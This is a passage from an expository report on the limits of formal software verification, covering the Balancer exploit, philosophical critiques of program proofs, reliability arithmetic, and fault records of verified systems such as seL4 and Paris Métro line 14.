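The most expensive of these failures happened at Balancer, an exchange made up of programs on a blockchain. Its pools hold several kinds of token, and anyone can swap one kind for another at a price calculated by a formula from the pool's contents. People who put tokens into a pool receive shares in it. On 3 November 2025, attackers emptied many of the pools in Balancer's second version.

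The programs calculate in whole numbers of a very small unit. When a user asked for a fixed amount of some token, the program converted that amount to a common scale and then worked out what the user had to pay. The conversion rounded down, in the user's favour. The programmers knew this was not strictly right. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) quotes their comment in the code that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

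The rounding error was minimal for ordinary swaps. Suppose a token converts at an invented rate of 1.2. A user who takes 4,000,000,004 units should pay for 4,800,000,004.8 but pays for 4,800,000,004. A user who takes 4 units should pay for 4.8 but pays for 4, a discount of 17 per cent. The error never exceeds one unit, so it matters only when the amounts are tiny.

The attackers made them tiny. In the pools they chose, the pool's own shares were among the tokens that people could swap, and Balancer let users owe shares for a short time. The attack then had three stages:

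1. The attackers swapped a large number of shares, which they did not yet own, for the pool's other tokens. This left the pool with very little in it.
2. They made swaps in which the rounding error was now large compared with the amounts. Each one lowered the value that the program calculated for the pool, and so the price of a share.
3. They bought shares at the reduced price, paid back what they owed and kept the difference.

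Certora, a company that sells formal verification, had examined these pools in 2022 with its proof tool and by hand. It says it proved that users' shares never add up to more than the total the pool has issued, and that nobody can create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets. The failure was in code that Certora had verified, but both properties can hold while attackers empty a pool through underpriced swaps, because neither restricts the price of a swap.

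Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw if they had been checked. The first is that swapping one token for another and back never leaves the user with more than they started with. The second is that no operation reduces the value of a share. Certora says it routinely proves properties like these for other clients.

Stating these properties in 2022 might still not have been enough. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simplified versions to make the proofs manageable, and it concedes that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. For Balancer's third version, Certora proved the swap-and-return property only for a simplified pool, because the full program was too complex for the tool.

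Trail of Bits had reported the same rounding problem in a different type of pool in October 2021, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The firm could not tell whether the problem was exploitable and marked its severity as "undetermined". When it reviewed the pools that attackers later emptied, in September 2022, the math library was outside the scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), from the security firm OpenZeppelin, write that their firm had audited only versions from before the flaw. So in 2022 one firm left the pools' mathematics out of its review and another simplified it, both for understandable reasons.

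All three firms sell security reviews and have reputations to protect. But Certora's statement is fairly credible where it reflects badly on the company, such as where Certora admits that its properties were too weak.

Estimates of the loss differ because attackers also robbed some projects that had copied Balancer's code. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer's own analysis puts the theft at $121.1 million, of which rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million. The security firm CertiK counts about $113 million stolen from Balancer itself and $16.2 million from two copies. That total of roughly $129 million is close to the $128 million in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025), published on the day of the attack.

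### Where the faults lay

No one has shown that a proof kernel accepted an invalid step in any of these cases. The faults came from specifications, models, connecting code and build-tool settings. Most were in code without proofs: 11 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems and nine of Kobeissi's 13. The two shares, both about 69 per cent, match by coincidence. Both samples are small, and the researchers chose where to look in each.

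Bug counts make the verified code look safer than it was. It had fewer faults, but Balancer's was the most expensive of all, and HACL\*'s two specification errors affected code that had passed its proofs. A bug in connecting code often causes a crash or an obviously wrong result on some machine, while a property missing from the specification causes no symptoms until someone exploits the gap.

Like the accident reports, these cases are a selection and cannot give a failure rate. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the same researchers used the same methods on different parts of a system. These studies found bugs around Verdi's protocol but not in it, and in CompCert's front end but not in its optimisation passes.

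None of these systems can injure anyone directly, although CompCert can compile software for machines that can. Some of their differences from life-critical software make their record look worse than it would be on a railway. Attackers search Balancer and Signal for a state in which they can exploit a fault. Trains trigger faults in a level crossing only by chance, so a fault that needs an extremely unlikely combination of events may never do harm there. Railways and aircraft also have protections outside the software, such as hardware interlocks.

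A level crossing's environment, however, is harder to describe than a blockchain program's. A blockchain program interacts mostly with other programs, which an engineer can in principle describe exactly, while the assumptions for a level crossing have to cover ice, worn brakes and impatient drivers. If specialists can leave out a property about the price of a swap, which involves only arithmetic, they can also leave out one about how a driver behaves.

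Outsiders found most of these bugs because anyone could download the code, the specifications and often the proofs. Manufacturers of signalling systems and flight controls seldom publish theirs, so researchers cannot easily repeat Fonseca's study on those systems. A lack of published bugs in verified railway software is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would be for HACL\*.

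## Theoretical arguments: what no proof about a program can establish

The verified systems described so far failed for particular reasons, such as a missing property or a wrong constant. Philosophers and computer scientists have also argued that some limits apply to every proof about a program. Only some of these limits matter much in practice.

### Proofs about models

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the warning software correct, but Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, sees no reason to think a proof would have prevented the alarm.

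Smith argues that programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and that any usable model leaves out most of the world. A proof compares the program with the specification, so it can't reveal that the model omits something, such as the moon. The computer, however, acts on the real world, including the parts the model omits. Smith would therefore call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same weakness, because people build the simulated world from the model too.

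Smith also gives an arithmetic example. A program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and its specification is A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and it can be proved to meet the specification. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. If the programmer also rules out −1, no program can meet the specification for a prime number such as 13. Smith still thinks proofs are worth attempting, because the attempt makes people spell out their model and often exposes mistakes in it.

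The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that logic can settle what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee the physical events a program causes when it runs on a machine. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". Critics replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, that he had misrepresented the field and that it did not aim at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagreed more about how people described proofs than about the proofs themselves.

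The best reply to both men is that all engineering mathematics is about models. Structural engineers calculate with idealised beams, and their bridges stand up. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, observes that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem, and it has had dramatic effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary.

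This reply shows that proofs about models are useful, but it doesn't fully answer Smith. Physicists have spent a century testing the assumptions behind E = mc², whereas the Thule designers' assumptions about radar echoes were new and nearly untested. Small errors in a model also matter more for software. If a beam is a little weaker than the engineer calculated, it carries a little less weight, and a safety margin covers the difference. But a program can behave completely differently after a tiny change in its input, as the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out. The overflow on Ariane 5 is an example.

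Fetzer's concern, the gap between program and machine, has so far caused few known accidents. Prokop traced none of her 55 incidents to a compiler or an operating system, although the pitch-down of an A320 over Florida may turn out to be a hardware failure. The failures of Ariane 5, the 737 MAX and Hakuto-R fall under Smith's concern, the gap between model and world.

### Proofs that nobody reads

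An older objection is about trust. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. They said that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody examines them this way, so they don't earn the same confidence. They also argued that real programs have very complex specifications and change constantly, and that even a small change may require an entirely new proof.

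A developer of statistical software agreed with them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He wrote that in ten years he had not met a single case where a proof would have been useful. He divided software errors into mistakes in the code and mistakes in the specification, a distinction the later accident counts also depend on.

Machine-checked proof has answered much of the argument against program verification in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). A proof kernel checks the millionth step as strictly as the first, so people need to trust only the kernel, which users test on thousands of unrelated proofs. After a change, engineers can rerun the proofs and see which ones fail. The automatic verifier that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought hopeless now exists for some kinds of property, as iFACTS shows.

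But a kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed. Someone still has to read the specification, and often nobody does. For example, the wrong rounding formula in libcrux went unnoticed in a public specification. The 1979 argument is therefore still good for specifications, though no longer for proofs. Specifications are usually shorter than proofs, so reviewing them is feasible, though some are very long.

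### Why undecidability is not the main obstacle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker's answer would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. People sometimes object on these grounds that verification is mathematically impossible.

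These theorems show that no single method works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, such as that a loop counting down from ten to zero will stop. They also choose which program to write, and can reject one that the tool fails to prove correct, even if it is correct.

Some short programs have never been proved to stop on every input. One starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that it always stops. For any given proof system, logicians can also construct programs that run for ever but cannot be proved to do so within that system. But a program can lower a barrier without such calculations.

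Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state. In practice there are far too many, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. This is the obstacle engineers usually meet, and it is why Certora simplified Balancer's mathematical functions.

### Verified parts in an unsafe whole

A proof about one component assumes something about the others. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers state this openly. They prove that component 1 provides guarantee G₁ as long as assumption A₁ holds, and that component 2 provides G₂ as long as A₂ holds. To combine the proofs they need three further results, each of which may use the environment assumptions W:

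- G₂ makes A₁ true.
- G₁ makes A₂ true.
- G₁ and G₂ together ensure the requirement R.

The first two look circular, because each component relies on the other. For properties of the form "this never happens", engineers can avoid the circularity by reasoning one time step at a time. They show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component keeps its guarantee at the next step if the other has kept its own so far. Without such an ordering, the reasoning can fail. For example, if each of two devices must send a message once the other has sent one, both can wait forever without violating their specifications.

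The level crossing shows how two verified components can be dangerous together. Suppose a railway adds a second track and gives each track its own controller, verified for a single-track crossing. Each controller sends "down" within 5 seconds of its own sensor's signal and "up" when its own train has left. The barrier follows the latest command and takes 10 seconds to move. Trains again take 30 seconds from sensor to crossing.

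| Seconds | Event | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Train 1 passes its sensor | Up |
| 5 | Controller 1 sends "down" | Starts to fall |
| 15 | | Down |
| 20 | Train 2 passes its sensor | Down |
| 25 | Controller 2 sends "down" | Stays down |
| 30 | Train 1 reaches the crossing | Down |
| 40 | Train 1 has left, and controller 1 sends "up" | Starts to rise |
| 50 | Train 2 reaches the crossing | Up |

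Both controllers have met their specifications, yet a train is on the crossing with the barrier up. Controller 2 protects its trains only if nothing else raises the barrier while one of them is near. Controller 1's specification allows it to raise the barrier then, so an engineer who tried to prove that G₁ makes A₂ true would fail and discover the problem. One repair is for each controller to keep a request for a lowered barrier active while its train is near, and for the barrier to rise only when neither request is active. The two proofs then combine.

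The method works only if someone writes the assumption down, and "nothing else commands this barrier" seems too obvious to write down when there is one track. It also doesn't help if every component follows the same mistaken idea. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier sent the commands. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed.

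Littlewood and Rushby mention no formal verification of this software. They trace the failure to a mistaken idea of what made a control computer "healthy", which was in the requirements for several components. They therefore recommend that a monitor check properties of the whole aircraft, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks, rather than the detailed requirements of each component.

### Leveson and Perrow on whole systems

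Leveson goes further and treats safety as a property that only a whole system can have. Whether a valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. In her accident model, STAMP, a person or program controls a process using a model of its state, and an accident happens when the control fails to keep the process within safe limits. The Zurich controller at Überlingen fits this description, since he didn't know that TCAS had already told the Tupolev to climb. In a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

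The incident counts don't support "virtually all", since both Prokop's and HSE's include many incidents with other causes. An analyst can also use the model to describe almost any past accident as a failure of control, so its fit with known accidents is weak evidence for it. A property of the whole system can still follow from proofs about its parts, as it does at the repaired crossing. Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, which researchers have tested in trials, derives limits for each component from the hazards of the whole system. Engineers could then verify the software against those limits.

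The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next and nobody can pause the process. He warned that extra safety devices can make such systems worse by adding new interactions. Several cases here match that warning, including Ariane's backup unit and the features that made Amazon's outage permanent. The Thule alarm caused no disaster because the system was loosely coupled and people had time to talk. Smith similarly suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

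Perrow offered no scale for complexity or coupling, so an analyst can decide after an accident that a system had too much of both. He also called accidents in such systems "inevitable" without saying how often they would happen, so one accident in a thousand years would be consistent with his theory. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which handle hazardous, fast-moving operations with few accidents. They credited training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting mistakes. Their examples show that good organisation can keep accidents rare for long periods, but not that it can prevent them altogether.

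### The arithmetic of extreme reliability

Testing the finished system for long enough might make up for what proofs leave open. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If the aircraft has 100 possible failures of this kind, each must happen no more than about once in a billion hours to keep the expected number across the fleet to one or fewer.

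Suppose failures occur at random with a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To be 99 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a run so long that a system at that limit would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of surviving it:

e^(−t/10⁹) ≤ 0.01, so t ≥ 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

One test machine would need to run for about 525,000 years. Littlewood and Rushby's fleet would supply less than 0.25% of the hours needed over its whole lifetime. The software must also stay unchanged throughout, the inputs must occur as often as they would in service, and the testers must notice every failure.

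Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined two ways round this. The first was to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, each removal cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, on average. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

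The second was to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

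Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short by several orders of magnitude. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment, and about whether it detects wrong answers, had become more important.

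The argument limits what people can know about a system's reliability before it enters service, but the system may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had enormous operating experience with apparently no critical failure, but such evidence arrives only after years of carrying passengers. Systems that act rarely and have a modest reliability target also need much less testing. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, testers need about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure.

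### What a proof can add

A long test gives evidence of how often a program fails, whereas a proof can support the belief that it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby call this "perfection", and *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines it as never failing in a specific operating environment. A correct program may not be perfect, because its specification may be wrong. Perfection also depends on the environment, so the inertial software may have been perfect on Ariane 4 even though it failed on Ariane 5.

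Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs. No feasible testing could justify that 1 per cent limit for a system in use for decades.

Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea to systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, where a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. Channel A is complex, and testing shows that it fails on a fraction p_A of demands. Channel B is simple enough to be perhaps perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not. The reasoning then goes as follows:

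1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, this never happens.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. The system therefore fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, which has probability p_A × p_B.

The last step can multiply the probabilities because whether B is imperfect is a fixed property of B and, once p_A is known, gives no further information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because a demand on which one fails is more likely to be a hard one, on which the other fails too.

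In practice an assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B and has to estimate them, and the two estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misread the requirement, B's developers may have misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a separate probability C that something common to both channels is wrong. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates, the probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most

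C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

For example, if C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Without channel B, the figure would be one in 1,000. The formula is valid only if C covers every link between the two estimates.

A better proof adds little after that. If stronger evidence for B lowers P_B to 10⁻³, the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Complete certainty that B is perfect, apart from causes common to both channels, would still leave 10⁻⁵. This remainder is C, which includes the chance that everyone misunderstood the requirement. British nuclear assessors do not accept a value below 10⁻⁵ for such common causes, however good the supporting argument.

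A later method avoids the independence condition but gives a weaker kind of answer. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is too, the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. That leaves up to 15 per cent doubt, which is a lot for a reactor.

The approach suits systems that have a safe state and a simple way to reach it, such as a reactor that can shut down. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A second channel can also act when it should not, and Littlewood and Rushby account for the consequences of such false activations separately. Estimating P_B is a harder problem. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a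 "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, any value for P_B is an expert's judgement.

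## Project records: how formally developed systems have performed

The closest thing to such figures is the record of faults reported by projects that used formal methods. This record contains most of the evidence that the methods prevent failures, but much of it comes from people who built the systems or sold the tools, so it matters who counted the faults.

### Paris Métro line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, first used formal methods on a program that already existed. In the late 1980s, it was preparing a train-control system with more than 60,000 lines of code when doubts arose about the software's safety. Engineers worked backwards from the code to a mathematical model, with help from the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that they found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before passenger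 service began in 1989. A second careful review without mathematics might also have found some of them.

RATP went on to support Abrial's B method, in which engineers prove a program while they write it. A much simplified railway example goes like this:

1. The engineers describe the state mathematically, for example as the set of track sections that contain a train. They also state an invariant, a property that must always hold, such as "no section contains two trains".
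2. They describe each operation and when it may happen. A train may enter a section only if the section is empty.
3. The tool produces a proof obligation, which is the B method's name for a verification condition. It states that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. The tool or a person proves it.
4. The engineers replace the set with something a computer can store, such as a row of true-or-false values, and prove that the new version does only what the old one allowed. They repeat this step, called refinement, until a translator can turn the result into ordinary code.

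As at the level crossing, the proofs rely on the track sensors, because they assume that the recorded state matches the track.

Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* reports that it had 19 trains, which could run 85 seconds apart. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), the developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. A message to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, adds that there were 27,800 proof obligations and that people had to guide 8.1 per cent of the proofs. Those proofs, about 2,250 in all, took 7.1 person-months, at roughly 15 per working day. The 7.1 person-months exclude the time spent writing the models, and the engineers verified only the functions that mattered for safety.

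Reportedly, nobody found a bug in the safety-critical software after the proofs were complete, either during functional, integration or on-site testing or in service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

Nine years without a known fault is limited evidence of reliability. If all 19 trains had run 18 hours a day, they would have accumulated about 1.1 million hours. With no failures in that time, one can be 95 per cent confident that the software fails less than about once in 375,000 hours. Civil aviation has a far stricter target of one failure in a billion hours. The absence of bugs in testing is more informative, since testers normally find many in a program of this size.

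No independent body seems to have published a fault record for line 14. The 2007 paper is on the website of Atelier B, the tool the developers used. CLEARSY, which sells the tool, wrote in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software remains reliable, but the line has grown a great deal since 1998 and the software may have changed with it. RATP validated the system itself and the French authorities approved it, so people outside the supplier did examine it. However, RATP was not neutral, because it had helped to develop the tool.

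The trains' software also ran on a coded processor, which protected them independently of the proofs. The processor attaches a check code to each value so that it can detect a corrupted calculation and stop the train safely. This catches many hardware errors and some compiler errors, which the B proofs assume do not occur, so the safety record reflects both the proofs and the processor. Matra, which built the system, had also opened a driverless metro in Lille in 1983, before the B method was available, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two systems.

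### The seL4 kernel

The record of the seL4 microkernel is easier to check because its code and proofs are public. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program may use and when it runs. In July 2009, seL4's developers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification. Later proofs for some processors cover the compiled machine code and security properties, such as preventing one program from changing another's data without permission.

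Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, and his colleagues reported in 2009 that limited testing and use in student projects had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, including typing slips, missing checks on user input and wrong assumptions about what always held at a given point in the program. None came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already corrected the detailed design while proving that it met the specification. More testing would presumably have found some of the 144, so that figure overstates how many defects only proof could find.

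The developers now claim, in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. They also acknowledge small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified versions depend on. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these classes:

- About 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors, and a similar amount for others.
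- About 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The handling of caches, which hold copies of recently used memory.
- The hardware, including devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device must not overwrite the kernel.

The proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets also leaves out timing. One program may still infer something from how long another takes.

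A recent bug came from the assumption about caches. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program on a 32-bit Arm processor could keep its permission for memory that was no longer mapped to a valid address. If the program then requested a cache operation on that memory, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. The developers rated the bug critical, and it had been in every earlier version, including verified ones. Programs built with the project's two standard frameworks do not receive the permissions needed to trigger it.

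The developers can still claim zero defects after this fault only because they draw the verification boundary to exclude it. Their proof assumes that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, and in this case one did. To their credit, they had listed this assumption publicly, but anyone who chose a verified version because it should keep running was still exposed to the crash. The developers had repaired a similar cache fault on 64-bit Arm processors two years earlier, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), although that one affected only unverified versions.

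The notes for versions 13 and 16, together with the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), describe five critical faults. Four affected only unverified versions. One of those four faults let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run any code inside the kernel. The fifth was the cache crash on 32-bit Arm.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of proof, because largely the same people wrote the verified and unverified code, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain why the faults are concentrated in the unverified part. Difficulty might explain some of the concentration, since the unverified versions include support for several processor cores and for virtual machines, which is hard to program. The developers have also found faults in code already in use while working on new proofs. They discovered several of the problems fixed in version 16 while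 verifying a variant of the kernel for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks.

Later in 2026, the project audited code that is in the verified versions but not covered by the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic, an AI company, for reporting some of the issues fixed in version 17.

June Andronick, one of the leaders of the seL4 verification, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, because the proofs apply only to particular configurations. Even a verified kernel does not keep programs apart if an engineer gives them access to each other's memory.

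### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested some of this technology against professional attackers in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The programme began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher, who described it with two colleagues in 2017. At the start, the attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software in languages that rule out common memory errors, and used formal proofs for some components. The attackers were given the source code and several weeks to study it, but could not take control again.

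Boeing applied the approach to Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its engineers put seL4 on the mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. This time the attackers started with control of a Linux system running on that computer. They could crash the Linux system but could not reach the rest of the helicopter.

These exercises had two advantages over most project records. The attackers were trying to make the systems fail, and the quadcopter exercise compared the old software with the new. But the researchers had changed the programming languages and the architecture as well as adding proofs, so the result does not show how much the proofs contributed. The exercises also tested security rather than safety in general, so they do not show, for example, whether the flight controls respond correctly to a failed sensor.

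### Three British projects that counted faults

CDIS, an information display for air traffic controllers in London, went into use in the early 1990s. Praxis, a British software company, wrote the system's central specification formally, then designed some parts of the program with formal methods and others without. It proved little about the code. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, used the project's fault reports to compare the parts. They found no compelling numerical evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. The delivered system was good for its time, with fewer than one reported fault per thousand lines, but Praxis had also reviewed the work carefully and tested each unit thoroughly. *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, a later critique of research on formal methods, calls the results inconclusive.

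SHOLIS, another Praxis system, advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can land or take off safely. It has about 27,000 lines of code and took 19 person-years, according to Huang and colleagues. Steve King of the University of York and three co-authors from the project asked in 2000, in "Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?", which activities found the most faults for their cost. The last column here divides each activity's share of the faults by its share of the effort:

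| Activity | Share of effort | Share of faults found | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 2.5% | 16% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 9.5% | 21.5% | 2.3 |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 17% | 26.25% | 1.5 |
| Proofs about the code | 4.5% | 5.25% | 1.2 |
| Unit tests | 25% | 15.75% | 0.6 |

Other activities, including management, account for the rest. Proofs about the specification took less than six months of one person's time and were about ten times as productive as unit tests, which check small pieces of the program separately. The proofs addressed questions like those Heitmeyer and Lynch asked about the level crossing, such as whether the stated rules contradict each other and whether they imply the safety properties.

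The comparison favours activities that come early, when there are more faults to find. It also counts every fault equally, although a mistake in a formula that is corrected the same day matters less than one that would have misled a ship's crew. System tests still found more than a fifth of the faults, which is more than the two kinds of proof found together. These figures are stronger evidence for proving properties of a specification than for proving the code, and they give no reason to drop system testing.

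The third project, Tokeneer, is a system that uses smart cards and fingerprints to control entry to a secure room. The US National Security Agency commissioned it from Praxis to see whether formal methods were practical, and later published the whole project. The core has about 10,000 lines of code and took 260 person-days, so building a small system to this standard need not take much labor.

Jim Woodcock, Emine Aydal and Rod Chapman looked for faults in Tokeneer in "The Tokeneer Experiments" (2010). Tests derived from the formal specification can only check whether the program matches that specification. The researchers therefore built a separate model in which users could act in ways the specification did not cover, and generated tests from that model. They reported nine anomalous behaviours. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar method to look for bugs outside the proofs of distributed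 systems, but the gap in Tokeneer concerned what people might do at a door.

### What else could explain the good results

Praxis built all three systems, as well as iFACTS for British air traffic controllers. The company was unusually careful, hiring specialists and reviewing its work thoroughly, so its programs might have had few faults even without proofs. Praxis staff also helped write the studies of SHOLIS and Tokeneer, while the outsiders who studied CDIS reached the most cautious conclusion. Three studies are too few to rule out chance, but this is what we would expect if developers judge their own methods favorably.

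The survey by Huang and colleagues covers more teams. They used a questionnaire and followed up references to identify 65 candidate systems, and they describe more than 30 of them. For commercial systems whose code is secret, they relied on documents, often written by the developers, and on interviews with the developers. The survey is a good source on what teams have managed to prove, but it cannot show how often such projects succeed, because it includes only systems that were both formally verified and in use. A team that ran out of money halfway through its proofs would not appear.

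The survey's effort figures also vary too widely to give a general rate per line. It lists 1.5 person-years for 35,000 lines on the Eurofighter Typhoon and 250 person-years for 150,000 lines on the Sizewell B reactor, which is almost 40 times as much effort per line. seL4 took more effort per line than either, at 31.2 person-years for a little over 10,000 lines. Some of these totals cover only the verification and others cover the whole project, and the teams proved very different properties with tools of different ages.

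Large, complicated programs are hard to prove, so teams that plan a proof usually keep the program small and simple. They may leave out features or avoid risky constructions. This reduces faults even if nobody finishes the proof, and a conventional team could do the same. Line 14 shows that the method can work on a larger program, but its software stayed at version 1.0 for at least nine years, so it wasn't exposed to the kind of failures that HSE traced to changes after commissioning.

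Only a randomised comparison could separate the effect of proof from that of the people who choose to use it. In the closest attempt, in 2002, Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson compared 20 undergraduate teams that each wrote a program to schedule lifts. The teams trained in formal analysis produced far more correct programs. But the researchers had not assigned students to the training at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or motivation from the start. The critique that called the CDIS results inconclusive described the experiment as welcome and rigorous evaluation of formal methods as too scarce.

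A professional version of the experiment would take 190 person-years if ten teams built SHOLIS, five with proofs and five without, and each needed the original 19 person-years. Five programs in each group might still be too few to reveal a difference in the rare failures that matter most for safety.

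## Experiments on finding gaps in specifications

Experiments on specifications take far less work than building the same system ten times, because a computer can rerun a proof after every small change. Several research groups have made such changes and rerun the proofs to look for gaps in the specifications of programs that had already passed verification. Other methods look for missing requirements before anyone writes a specification, and still others check assumptions while the system is running.

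### Changing a program that has passed its proof

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], it allows [1, 2, 6, 7], but also [1, 42, 100] and the empty list, so a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues give this example in *IronSpec* and note that many newcomers to verification make this mistake.

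An engineer can fix the specification by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. But the added condition can be too strict. If it required the output to equal the input, a correct sorting routine would fail on any list that wasn't already in order.

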